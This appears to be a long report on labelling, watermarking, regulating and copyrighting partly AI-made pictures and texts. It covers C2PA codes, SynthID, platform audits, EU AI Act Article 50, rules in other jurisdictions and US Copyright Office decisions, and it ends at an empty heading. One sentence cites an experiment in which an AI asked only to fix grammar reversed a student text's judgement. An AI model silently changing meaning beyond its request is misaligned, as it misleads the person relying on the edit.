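The action "edited" doesn't show whether the photographer used a brush or an AI model. For that, C2PA borrows a list of codes from the IPTC, the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for the news industry. The codes, known as digital source types, describe how someone made a picture. Three of them would apply to different AI versions of the street scene:

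| What AI does to the street scene | Source-type code | Approximate AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes noise from the whole frame | algorithmicallyEnhanced | Up to 100% |
| Erases the passer-by and fills in the wall | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A few per cent |
| Generates an entirely new street scene in its place | trainedAlgorithmicMedia | 100% |

"Trained algorithmic media" means content made by a model that learned from examples, including the output of today's image generators. The middle code is for a mix of such content and other material. The IPTC introduced it for inpainting and for outpainting, in which AI extends a picture beyond its edges, and gave an AI-extended version of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* as an example. An older code, compositeSynthetic, covers any composite with at least one synthetic element but doesn't specify that AI was involved. Google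 Search has been able to read the newer code since July 2024, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024).

The codes record the kind of process used, so they are a poor guide to how much of the picture AI changed. Noise removal can alter almost every pixel and still get the mildest code. The middle code would apply both to removing a speck of dust from the sky and to removing a pistol from a man's hand. The IPTC deliberately has no code for "deepfake", because its vocabulary does not cover the maker's intent.

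Inpainting often changes the whole photograph slightly, as the tests of image detectors showed. The middle code should still apply, since its definition names inpainting. A reader of the code would learn that part of the scene is new, but not which part.

### A watermark on part of a picture

Google Photos has used the SynthID watermark since February 2025 to mark pictures that people edit with Reimagine, a generative feature of its Magic Editor. Google warned in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that some edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background.

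Size matters because unmarked pixels dilute the signal, as unmarked words do in a text. In a simplified model, if the mark covers a share s of the picture, a test of the whole picture has a signal s times as strong as it would be for a fully marked one. A test of the marked region alone has a signal √s times as strong. For an edit covering 0.5% of the picture, a signal of 100 standard deviations would shrink to

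100 × 0.005 = 0.5 in the whole picture, or 100 × √0.005 = 7.1 in the region alone.

Someone who knew where to look would find the mark easily, but a check of the whole picture would miss it. SynthID's real detector is more complicated than this, but it also has less evidence to work with when an edit is small.

Localised watermarks are designed to show which region is marked as well. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) introduced WAM, a detector that scores each pixel for the presence of a watermark and reads a hidden message, which could identify the tool. The researchers pasted watermarked rectangles of different sizes into the centre of unmarked 512 × 512 pixel photographs. In some tests they also cropped the picture to its upper left quarter and enlarged that to the original size.

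WAM separated marked from unmarked pixels accurately, even after cropping, until the watermark covered 95% of the picture. At that point it tended to classify every pixel as marked. Doing so would give an overlap score (IoU) of 0.95 for the marked pixels and 0 for the unmarked ones, an average of 0.48. An earlier method, EditGuard, did worse overall and failed on cropped pictures.

The failure at 95% also matters if a camera watermarks the whole photograph when it takes it, so that a later edit leaves a gap. Researchers have suggested doing this for speech recorders, and *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) describes image methods that work this way, with a fragile mark that breaks wherever someone changes the picture. If WAM misses gaps that cover 5% of a picture, it would also miss most erased passers-by. But the test may exaggerate the problem, because a centred rectangle covering 95% of the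 picture leaves only a thin border unmarked, about six pixels wide if the rectangle has the same shape as the picture. A compact gap of the same area could be easier to find.

### Phones and photo apps

Most people edit photographs on a phone, where generative editing is now standard. *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers* reports that Google's and Samsung's phones let users erase people, move them and add new objects. Apple's Photos app already had Clean Up, a tool for erasing objects, and Apple announced more generative features for iOS 27, its 2026 phone software.

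Google announced in October 2024 that its Photos app would display information about AI edits (Fisher, 2024, *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos*). Apple chose Google's SynthID watermark for iOS 27, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*) found SynthID in test images from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google, so the mark may no longer mean that someone used a Google tool.

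Adobe attaches C2PA data automatically where new laws require it, and users can't turn this off for the content those laws cover. The data can include the AI model, the date and whether AI generated the whole picture or modified an existing one. Adobe doesn't automatically add a visible label, so viewers see the data only if another program displays it.

### What a copy loses

A screenshot copies what is on the screen into a new file, which lacks the old file's record even if the two pictures look identical. A program that re-encodes a picture turns the file into pixels and writes them out again, perhaps at a smaller size or in another format, and the record survives only if the program is designed to keep it.

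An editing program that doesn't support C2PA may drop the record or copy the old one into the edited file. If it copies the old record, the hash no longer matches the picture, so software that checks the record can detect that someone has changed the file, but not how.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading as ways pictures lose their file records. A missing record is therefore weak evidence about a photograph's history. The photograph may have come from an older camera, an AI generator that doesn't write records, or a friend who sent a screenshot.

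Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to social networks in September 2026 and downloaded them again where they could. Most of the original metadata was gone. The signals that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read, which include SynthID. TikTok was the only network that consistently added a new record showing that it had labelled the file as AI.

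A watermark is more likely than the file record to reach the viewer, but the record contains more useful information. For the street scene, a surviving watermark would show that AI had been used, but not that a person had been removed from the photograph.

### The "Made with AI" dispute

Meta's attempt to label AI pictures on Facebook and Instagram grew out of a case about a video edited without AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden that looped a moment with his granddaughter to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up, and its Oversight Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because the manipulated-media policy covered only changes made with AI. But in February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025).

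Meta introduced the label "Made with AI" in May 2024. It applied the label based on people's own declarations of AI use and on industry-standard codes in the file. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera.

In a test reported in PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024), a journalist used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny mark from the wall in a photograph of a building. Instagram labelled the uploaded image "Made with AI". Removing the same mark with the Spot Healing Brush or Content-Aware Fill produced no label, although the image looked the same. In June, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) repeated the test with a speck on a photograph taken on 35 mm film and got the same result.

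Instagram treated two nearly identical photographs differently because Generative Fill had added a code to the file and the older tools had not. The "Made with AI" label was accurate about the tool, but it was misleading because a reader would reasonably take it to mean that AI had generated the whole scene.

In July 2024, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta's explanation that minor changes with retouching tools had triggered the old label. The new wording was vaguer and so less likely to be wrong, but it appeared on the same pictures. PetaPixel complained in *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) that a photographer who used Photoshop still got the same label as someone who had generated an entire image.

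That September, Meta announced a more substantial change. Pictures that its systems identified as AI-generated would keep the visible label, but for pictures that AI had only edited, the information would move to the post's menu. The IPTC codes make this distinction possible. The change solved the photographers' main problem, but it treated erasing a speck the same as erasing a person, since both are edits.

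Few people are likely to look in the menu. According to Meta, the visible "AI info" label appeared on Instagram more than a trillion times from 1 to 29 October 2024, on over 330 million items. Users clicked on it or interacted with it in some other way about 60 million times, or roughly 6 times for every 100,000 appearances. Some people will have understood the label without clicking, but people who see no label have even less reason to open the menu.

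### Meta's policy now

Meta's systems still mislabel some edited photographs. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (September 2026) summarised reports that an AI label had appeared on photographs after people used the background remover in Canva, a design program, while some fully AI-generated images had no label. Under Meta's stated policy, photographs that AI had only modified should not have had a visible label.

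Until December 2026, Meta required people to label realistic AI video and audio, but not still images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reported that the requirement now also covers realistic AI-generated images. If Meta detects an unlabelled one, it limits the post's reach and notifies the poster, who can then add the label or ask for a review. Meta will no longer recommend accounts to new audiences if they repeatedly break the rule.

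Being able to request a review is useful for photographers, because many platforms have not offered one. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the policies of 40 platforms and found 13 that said they label AI content automatically. Only Pinterest and Vimeo had an appeal process for wrongly labelled human-made work.

Instagram's new disclosure requirement exempts minimally edited images. AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) gives cropping, trimming and brightness adjustments as examples of minor edits. Erasing a passer-by with AI changes the picture more than any of those, but most of the street scene still came from a camera, so it is unclear whether the photographer would have to add a label. AiSeek also describes a separate Instagram label, "Captured with a camera", for pictures with a verified camera origin. That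 label also allows minor edits, and it is unclear whether the photograph would still qualify with the passer-by erased.

Other platforms describe AI edits differently. When Rijsbosch and colleagues examined the labels in August 2026, TikTok's automatic label could open a note that distinguished "AI-modified" from "AI-generated" content. YouTube required disclosure when AI had "meaningfully" altered or generated photorealistic content. X's label read "Made with AI", the phrase Meta had dropped two years earlier, and clicking on it gave no further explanation.

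### Do platforms read the records?

Platforms have become better at labelling AI-generated files, but they still miss many. In three audits, testers uploaded such files and counted the labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts in 2025 and found correct labels on 169 (33%). It repeated the test in spring 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 17 files from ten AI tools that September, and the platforms labelled 36 of their 59 uploads (61%).

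| Platform | Indicator, spring 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |

Instagram's large apparent improvement is uncertain because the audits used different files and the later percentage is based on 17 uploads. Indicator used tools from only Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that the result could depend on the device used for the upload.

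Many failures in the spring audit came from incompatible records. Meta's generator put the source-type code in ordinary photo metadata, while Google's and OpenAI's put it inside a C2PA manifest. The IPTC concluded that Instagram apparently read the code only from ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only from C2PA manifests. Pinterest looked in both places but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA data. The IPTC recommended that AI companies write the code in both places.

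Instagram has probably started reading C2PA data since then. In September it labelled an image and a video from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and C2PA data was the only AI signal in either file. But C2PA data in a file still didn't guarantee a label. X labelled only seven of the 17 test files, though 15 had a detectable signal, and it missed both files from Adobe.

Posts by ordinary users are a harder test, because people may have removed the signals. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "war", "police" and "storm". They identified 43 as deepfakes under the European Commission's guidelines, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. A label can also be easy to miss. In the researchers' larger collection of posts, only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, and the rest were in the post's description.

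All three upload audits used wholly generated files, so they don't show how often platforms recognise an edited photograph. PetaPixel's tests with specks are more relevant, but they date from 2024 and cover only a few pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined some posts with partly generated material, but they didn't report a separate labelling rate for these posts and found it especially hard to decide which of them counted as deepfakes.

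If Meta follows its stated policy, Instagram would show the street scene edited in Photoshop without a visible label and mention AI only in the menu. Someone could then post a screenshot of it on X, which would have no C2PA record and probably no SynthID mark, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found none in their Adobe files. Without either, X could not tell from the file that AI was used, and its users would see an empty street with no sign of the edit.

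## When does the law require a label on work that AI only helped to make?

EU law requires a visible label on AI-assisted work in two main cases. The first is a picture or recording that AI has changed so that people could mistake it for authentic. The second is a text on a matter of public interest that nobody properly reviewed before publication. Neither rule sets a minimum percentage of AI content.

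China, India, California and South Korea have their own rules, which differ mainly in whether they exempt small edits and whether the duty falls on the company behind the AI tool, the platform or the person who publishes the result.

### Two duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses one for professional purposes. If a newspaper's picture desk edits a photograph with Photoshop's AI tools, Adobe is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer. Someone who uses the same tools to edit holiday pictures for fun is neither a provider nor a deployer.

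Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The mark can be a watermark or signed metadata, which viewers may not notice. The duty doesn't apply if the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell the public when they publish a deepfake, or an AI-generated or AI-manipulated text on a matter of public interest. People must be able to see or hear this notice without special software. Artistic works can carry a more discreet notice, and a text needs none if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Both paragraphs have exceptions for criminal investigations.

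The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these rules. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. Under the guidelines, Article 50(2) covers content that mixes human and AI material, as long as the AI's part goes beyond the exceptions.

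### Which edits need a hidden mark?

The Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit goes further if it materially changes the content in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent". These are some of the examples in the guidelines:

| Medium | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, minor polishing, translation | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
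| Pictures | Minor cropping and colour correction, removing noise or red-eye, deleting a background, colouring a black-and-white photograph | Removing, adding or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes, swapping faces, altering someone's skin colour |
| Sound and video | Equalisation, slight changes of speed, limited stabilisation | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice, realistic video of events that never happened |

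How much of the work AI did matters little to whether the law requires a mark. Colouring an old photograph changes nearly every pixel and needs no mark, while removing one person may change 1% of the pixels and need one. The legal test comes closest to measuring the effect on the audience.

A cloned voice normally needs a mark, but the guidelines exempt a customised synthetic voice that lets a disabled person communicate. AI generates all the sound in both cases, but the disabled person supplies the words and the software only makes them audible.

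Some of the guidelines' examples are hard to reconcile with their definition. The guidelines exempt deleting a background, yet this could hide where someone took a photograph. Their treatment of style is also unclear. A chatbot might reword a student's essay in a livelier style without changing the argument. Under the general definition, a material change of style is enough to require a mark, but in the example of rewriting, the style, structure and meaning all change. A company could reasonably conclude that the essay needs a mark or that it doesn't, and such rewording is one of the most common uses of a chatbot.

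The exemption depends on what the AI did to the content, not on what the user asked for, so a tool that both generates and corrects text doesn't have to mark its minor corrections. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, an AI asked to fix only the grammar in a student's text reversed the text's judgement of self-driving cars. That output would need a mark, even though the request was for minor corrections.

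A provider may leave a chatbot's translation unmarked, because the meaning is still the author's. This exemption is surprising, since the translation can carry a strong watermark.

A test based on meaning is hard for providers to apply. Photoshop can record that a user erased a person, but it can't determine whether that person was a stranger in a holiday snapshot or a minister at a secret meeting. The provider's safest course is to mark every generative edit, including many that the law exempts.

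### When is an edited photograph a deepfake?

Under the AI Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic picture of a person who could plausibly exist counts, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

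The guidelines give removing a passer-by as an example of a background edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake, so the photographer who erased one from a street scene would probably need no visible label. The Commission is stricter about journalistic images and warns that substantial AI editing of the background can affect whether people consider a picture authentic. A newspaper that erased someone from a photograph of a demonstration could easily need a label, particularly if the person's presence was part of the story.

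In advertising, whether a picture is a deepfake also depends on context, even when AI made most of the pixels. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape isn't a deepfake if the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car, but an AI-generated picture that makes the car look better than it is can be a deepfake.

Publishers have to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the picture, including children and people who know little about AI. The picture may count as a deepfake if it would fool some of those people. But publishers don't have to anticipate that a stranger will copy the picture and spread it elsewhere.

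The label must be clear when someone first sees the picture, so a notice "hidden under layers of menu options" doesn't count. Instagram mentions AI edits only in a post's menu, which would not satisfy a newspaper's duty to label a deepfake. Instagram has no such duty for other people's posts, because a platform that only distributes them is not a deployer. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to deal with systemic risks such as disinformation, and lists prominent labels as one possible measure.

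### Films, songs and satire

Artists must still disclose deepfakes, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, such as a film in which AI makes a real actor look younger. If a work is also informative, the ordinary rule applies, so a documentary maker who alters historical footage can't rely on the lighter one.

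The Commission treats AI-generated settings in films differently from AI-generated performances. A scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city isn't a deepfake, because audiences expect invented scenery, but a digital replica of a dead actor usually is.

The guidelines also list AI-generated music that resembles the style of existing artists as an artistic deepfake. The first version of "I Run", in which AI transformed the producer's singing voice, might fall under this rule if it came out now. That would depend more on whether listeners would mistake the voice for an authentic one than on how much of the song was synthetic.

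### Text that an editor has revised

The rule on text covers only published writing that informs the public about matters such as politics, health, science or the economy. It doesn't cover a student's essay, a fantasy novel or an ordinary product description.

Even a small AI contribution can be enough to require a label. The Commission's examples include an article on diets and disease in which AI manipulated only some parts, and an AI summary of a human-written newspaper article. Each needs a label unless it qualifies for the exception for human review.

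That exception has two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must exercise real control. Fact-checking is the minimum, and correcting the spelling alone isn't enough. Second, a person or organisation must take legal responsibility for publishing the text, and the public must be able to find out who that is.

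Whether an article needs a label therefore depends more on whether anyone checked the text than on how much of it AI wrote. An article drafted entirely by AI needs no label if an editor has checked it properly, while a mostly human article with one unchecked AI paragraph may need one.

For the exception to apply, the human review must also come after any substantive rewriting by AI. Suppose an editor checks the facts in an AI-drafted report on flood defences and approves it. If a colleague then has a chatbot substantively rewrite two paragraphs, the newspaper must review the report again or label it.

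The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to name the responsible person and document how they organise reviews. They don't have to record each review, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A publisher might still want such records in case a regulator later doubts that a review took place. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that the product manager Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa advises noting who reviewed a text, when, and why they were qualified.

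### "Fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

The first draft of the Code, published in December 2025, would have required signatories to sort deepfakes and public-interest texts into two classes. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the first as fully AI-generated, with no part made by a human author, and the second as AI-assisted or AI-manipulated.

The second draft dropped this requirement. In March 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* that the taxonomy had been "completely removed" as part of a more flexible approach. The final Code, which followed on 10 June, doesn't restore it.

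Three optional icons still reflect the distinction: one for fully AI-generated content, one for human-made content that AI has partially modified, and a basic one for any AI involvement. A signatory can also design its own label if it follows the Code's rules on design and placement.

According to PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained*, the "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. The "partially AI-modified" icon is for human-made work that AI changed later. An AI draft that a person then revised fits neither description, so only the basic icon clearly applies.

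Copyright may be one reason for keeping the distinction optional. The law firm Bird & Bird, in an analysis reported by PPC Land, notes that the word "generated" could suggest that a work has no human author. A publisher can avoid this by using "modified" where that is accurate. In the Commission's user tests, people also noticed and understood the basic icon better when it came with a word such as "modified".

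Before the guidelines appeared, aicentral's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* argued that the second draft left open the main question of definition, which is when content becomes AI-generated in a way that requires disclosure. The guidelines partly answer this by exempting edits that leave the meaning intact. They don't set a fixed boundary, and many of their answers depend on the individual case.

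### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with one temporary exception. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers whose generative systems were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), the rule on hidden marks. The stated reason was to give them time to adapt without disrupting the market. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the change was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before Article 50 began to apply.

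| Situation | Date from which the duty applied |
|---|---|
| Hidden marks, for an image generator launched in June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Hidden marks, for an image generator launched on 3 August 2026 | 3 August 2026 |
| Visible label, for a newspaper using either generator | 2 August 2026 |

For four months, a newspaper might have to label a deepfake even though the tool that made it didn't yet have to mark it. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that someone checking a picture doesn't have to try each company's detector separately.

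Nobody has to label older deepfakes retroactively. For text, the requirement depends on the date of publication, so an article that AI wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label unless it qualifies for the human-review exception.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

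### China, India, California and South Korea

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They build on 2023 rules for "deep synthesis", a term that covers AI tools for generating and editing content, including image enhancement and restoration (Article 23). Article 16 requires services offering these tools to add an unobtrusive mark to whatever people generate or edit with them. Neither the Measures nor the 2023 rules have a general exception for standard editing.

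China sets a higher threshold for visible labels. Article 17 of the 2023 rules requires them where a service could confuse the public, for example by writing like a person, swapping faces or significantly changing content. Article 10 of the 2025 Measures also requires people who publish synthetic content online to declare it. Platforms then check files for hidden marks and can label a post as suspected AI content even if the user has declared nothing.

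India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026. The new rules cover audio and visual content that AI or other software has created or altered so that it looks real, and that people could mistake for a real person or event. They exempt routine, good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it doesn't materially change the meaning. Text is outside the definition. The duties apply to the services that make such content and to large social media platforms, which must ask users to declare it. The government's October 2025 draft had no exception for routine editing and would have required a label covering at least 10% of a picture.

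California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by Assembly Bill 853 in 2025, has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. They must also let users add a visible one, including to content that the system only altered. The Act doesn't explicitly exempt minor edits, but it wouldn't cover a simple colour filter that isn't generative AI. From 2027, large platforms must show users provenance data indicating that AI generated or "substantially altered" the content. The Act doesn't require marks on text or require newspapers to label their pictures.

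South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires businesses that offer generative AI products or services to indicate that AI generated the output. If the output is a sound, picture or video that people could hardly distinguish from reality, the business must make clear to them that AI generated it, though it may do so discreetly for artistic work. The article has no express exception for small edits. The duty doesn't apply to a newspaper or film-maker that only uses someone else's AI tool.

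### Three cases

Suppose a photographer uses AI to correct the colours of a portrait. A newspaper erases a person from a news photograph with a generative tool and presents the result as genuine. The same newspaper publishes an AI-drafted report on a local election after an editor has checked the facts and revised it. The rules would probably apply as follows:

| Regime | Colour-corrected portrait | News photograph with a person removed | AI draft revised by an editor |
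|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No mark or label | Hidden mark by the tool if the meaning changes, and a visible label by the newspaper if viewers would be misled | Hidden mark by the tool, no visible label |
| China | Hidden mark, no visible label | Hidden mark, declaration by the newspaper when it posts the picture, and a visible label if the change is significant | Visible label and declaration, with no express exception for revision |
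| India | No mark or label | Visible label and metadata from the tool, and a label on large social platforms | Not covered |
| California | Hidden disclosure possible if a large generative tool made the change | Hidden disclosure by a large tool, visible one optional | Not covered |
| South Korea | Unclear, since small edits have no express exception | Notice by the tool's operator, none required from the newspaper | Notice by the tool's operator, none required from the newspaper |

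The rules differ most on the article. The EU waives the label if an editor takes responsibility for the text, China still expects one, and India and California don't regulate the text at all. The photograph gets some kind of mark or notice in most of the regimes, but a newspaper reader might see one only in the EU or China, or on a large platform in India.

### Should small edits be exempt?

The argument for a threshold is that people learn very little from a label that appears on nearly everything. In recital 133 of the AI Act, EU lawmakers justified their exception for standard editing on grounds of proportionality. Photographers made a similar complaint about Instagram's "Made with AI" label in 2024.

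Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 80 have no AI edits, 900 have harmless ones and 20 have misleading ones. If every edited photograph has a label, only 20 of the 920 labelled photographs (2%) are misleading, so most people will probably learn to ignore the label. Now suppose a threshold limits labels to 15 of the misleading photographs and 30 of the harmless ones. A third of the labelled photographs are then misleading, which makes the label a useful warning. However, the other five misleading photographs have no label, and some viewers may trust them more as a result.

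The case against a threshold is that a small edit can deceive people as thoroughly as a large one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues make this point about speech, and Tan and colleagues about pictures. The Associated Press's 2023 guidance doesn't allow staff to use generative AI to add or remove any element of a photograph.

The law should not base the labelling requirement on the share of a work that AI made, because a small edit can change the meaning. If the law exempted edits to less than 1% of a picture, a newspaper could use AI to erase a pistol from a man's hand without telling anyone. The EU and India avoid this problem because their exceptions depend on whether the meaning changes.

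A threshold based on meaning has a different weakness, which is that the person who made the edit is often the first to apply it. A publisher who wants to mislead readers is unlikely to admit that a person removed from a picture was important. In the EU, anyone can complain to the authorities, but many people may have seen the picture by then.

The law could require hidden marks on all generative edits and visible labels only on those that change the meaning. This would answer much of both objections. Hidden marks don't tire readers, and they give journalists and regulators a reason to look more closely at a picture whose publisher hasn't declared any use of AI. China's rules come closest to this. The approach fails if platforms turn every hidden mark into the same visible label, as Instagram did in 2024.

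## Which parts of a partly AI-made work can be copyrighted?

In the United States, people can copyright their own expression in a mixed work, such as text, a drawing or an arrangement of pictures, but not the parts that AI generated. The proportion made by AI doesn't decide whether a work can be registered. The US Copyright Office has registered a limited claim in a picture made entirely of AI-generated elements, but it refused an artist who had entered at least 624 prompts, because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated material from his claim. A Chinese court has given prompts more weight.

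### Why the Office divides a work

Copyright covers expression, such as particular words, lines and sounds, but not facts or ideas. It covers only what the claimant created, so someone who publishes an old novel with a new introduction can claim the introduction but not the novel.

The author must also be human. A federal appeals court refused copyright protection for a wildflower garden because natural forces had shaped it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another appeals court applied the same principle to a picture whose owner named his AI system as the author. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The ruling does not settle how copyright applies when a person did some of the work.

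Copyright begins when a person creates a work, even if they don't register it. But a registration certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid, so a certificate covering all of a partly AI-made work would seem to give the applicant rights over material that nobody owns. If the work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant therefore has to disclose that material and exclude it from the claim.

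A short statement is enough. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which government lawyers filed in the Allen case, applicants needn't give "the precise proportions of the work" that each tool created. Applicants who leave out the statement risk losing their registration. In 2023, a court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material by someone else. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later, according to the 2026 filing, thousands of registered works had been created using AI.

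### Four kinds of human contribution

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) sets out how existing law applies to what people contribute:

| What the person does | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Only writes prompts | Nothing in the output |
| Gives the AI their own drawing or text | Whatever remains perceptible in the output |
| Selects and arranges AI-generated material | The selection and arrangement, if creative enough |
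| Modifies AI-generated material | The modifications, if creative enough |

The Office considers prompts to be instructions that convey ideas, while the AI system determines how to express them. The government's brief compares the user to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It also cites a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" that produced twelve pictures of green owl-shaped jugs, all with different shapes, shades and eyes. If one prompt can produce twelve pictures this different, its writer didn't choose most of what is in any of them.

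Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* quotes the US Copyright Office's conclusion that time and effort spent revising prompts are irrelevant to whether the output can be copyrighted. The text of a creative prompt can have its own copyright, as Troutman (2025) notes, but that copyright doesn't cover the resulting picture.

An author doesn't have to make the work by hand. In a 1991 case, an appeals court accepted that a man who assembled several maps and gave a printer detailed instructions could be the author of the combined map, because the printer only had to transcribe his expression. The dispute over prompts is therefore about how much they leave for the machine to decide. The Copyright Office limited its conclusion to technology generally available in early 2025, so a system that followed detailed prompts much more closely could change the answer.

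The second row of the table covers many works in which human and AI contributions are entangled. The artist Kristina Kashtanova drew a picture by hand and gave it to the image generator Stable Diffusion with a prompt that included "cinematic lighting". The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but excluded all non-human expression, according to IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025).

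A text that AI has reworded is harder to divide into human and AI parts. If a chatbot replaces nearly all the words in a student's sentence, the claim is still hers, but copyright does not protect ideas, and almost none of her expression remains. In a whole essay, she might still have a copyright in the structure or in passages that the chatbot did not change.

### "Zarya of the Dawn"

The Office's first well-known decision on a mixed work concerned *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that interleaved Kashtanova's writing with pictures they made using the image generator Midjourney. Kashtanova described using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the book without knowing about the AI, then started proceedings to cancel the registration when it found out.

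In 2023 the US Copyright Office replaced Kris Kashtanova's registration for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* with a narrower one. Kashtanova could claim the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures with the text on each page, but not the AI-generated pictures themselves. The Office accepted that edits to individual pictures could also count as human authorship.

Under the decision, someone who copied whole pages of the book could infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but someone who took a single unedited picture probably wouldn't. By the same reasoning, Telisha Jones could probably claim copyright in the lyrics she wrote for Xania Monet's songs, but not in the generated singing.

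### "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

The next case had no human-written text or hand-drawn lines to separate out. Kent Keirsey, head of the AI company Invoke, generated a picture by prompting for faces in fractured glass and spaghetti for hair. He then used inpainting to change it region by region, choosing where to inpaint and which of several results to keep. The finished picture contains 35 inpainted elements, including a half-melted slice of cheese on a head.

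The Office at first refused to register the picture for lack of human authorship. Invoke then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025, according to a CNET report quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025). Invoke (2025) had claimed copyright only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, not in the parts themselves.

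This picture has some copyright protection even though AI generated all of it. Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025) reports that Keirsey's changes took only ten minutes and that the first and final versions look much alike. The protection is narrow, so another artist could probably copy the slice of cheese, but a close copy of the whole composition might infringe.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World welcomed the registration but called the Office's distinction between prompts and inpainting false, since a user normally tells the inpainting tool what to generate with a prompt. That objection has some merit. Inpainting gives the user control over where each element goes, which a single prompt for the whole picture may not, but a user could also get that control by asking a newer AI editor to move the cheese to the left, without marking a region.

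### Allen v. Perlmutter

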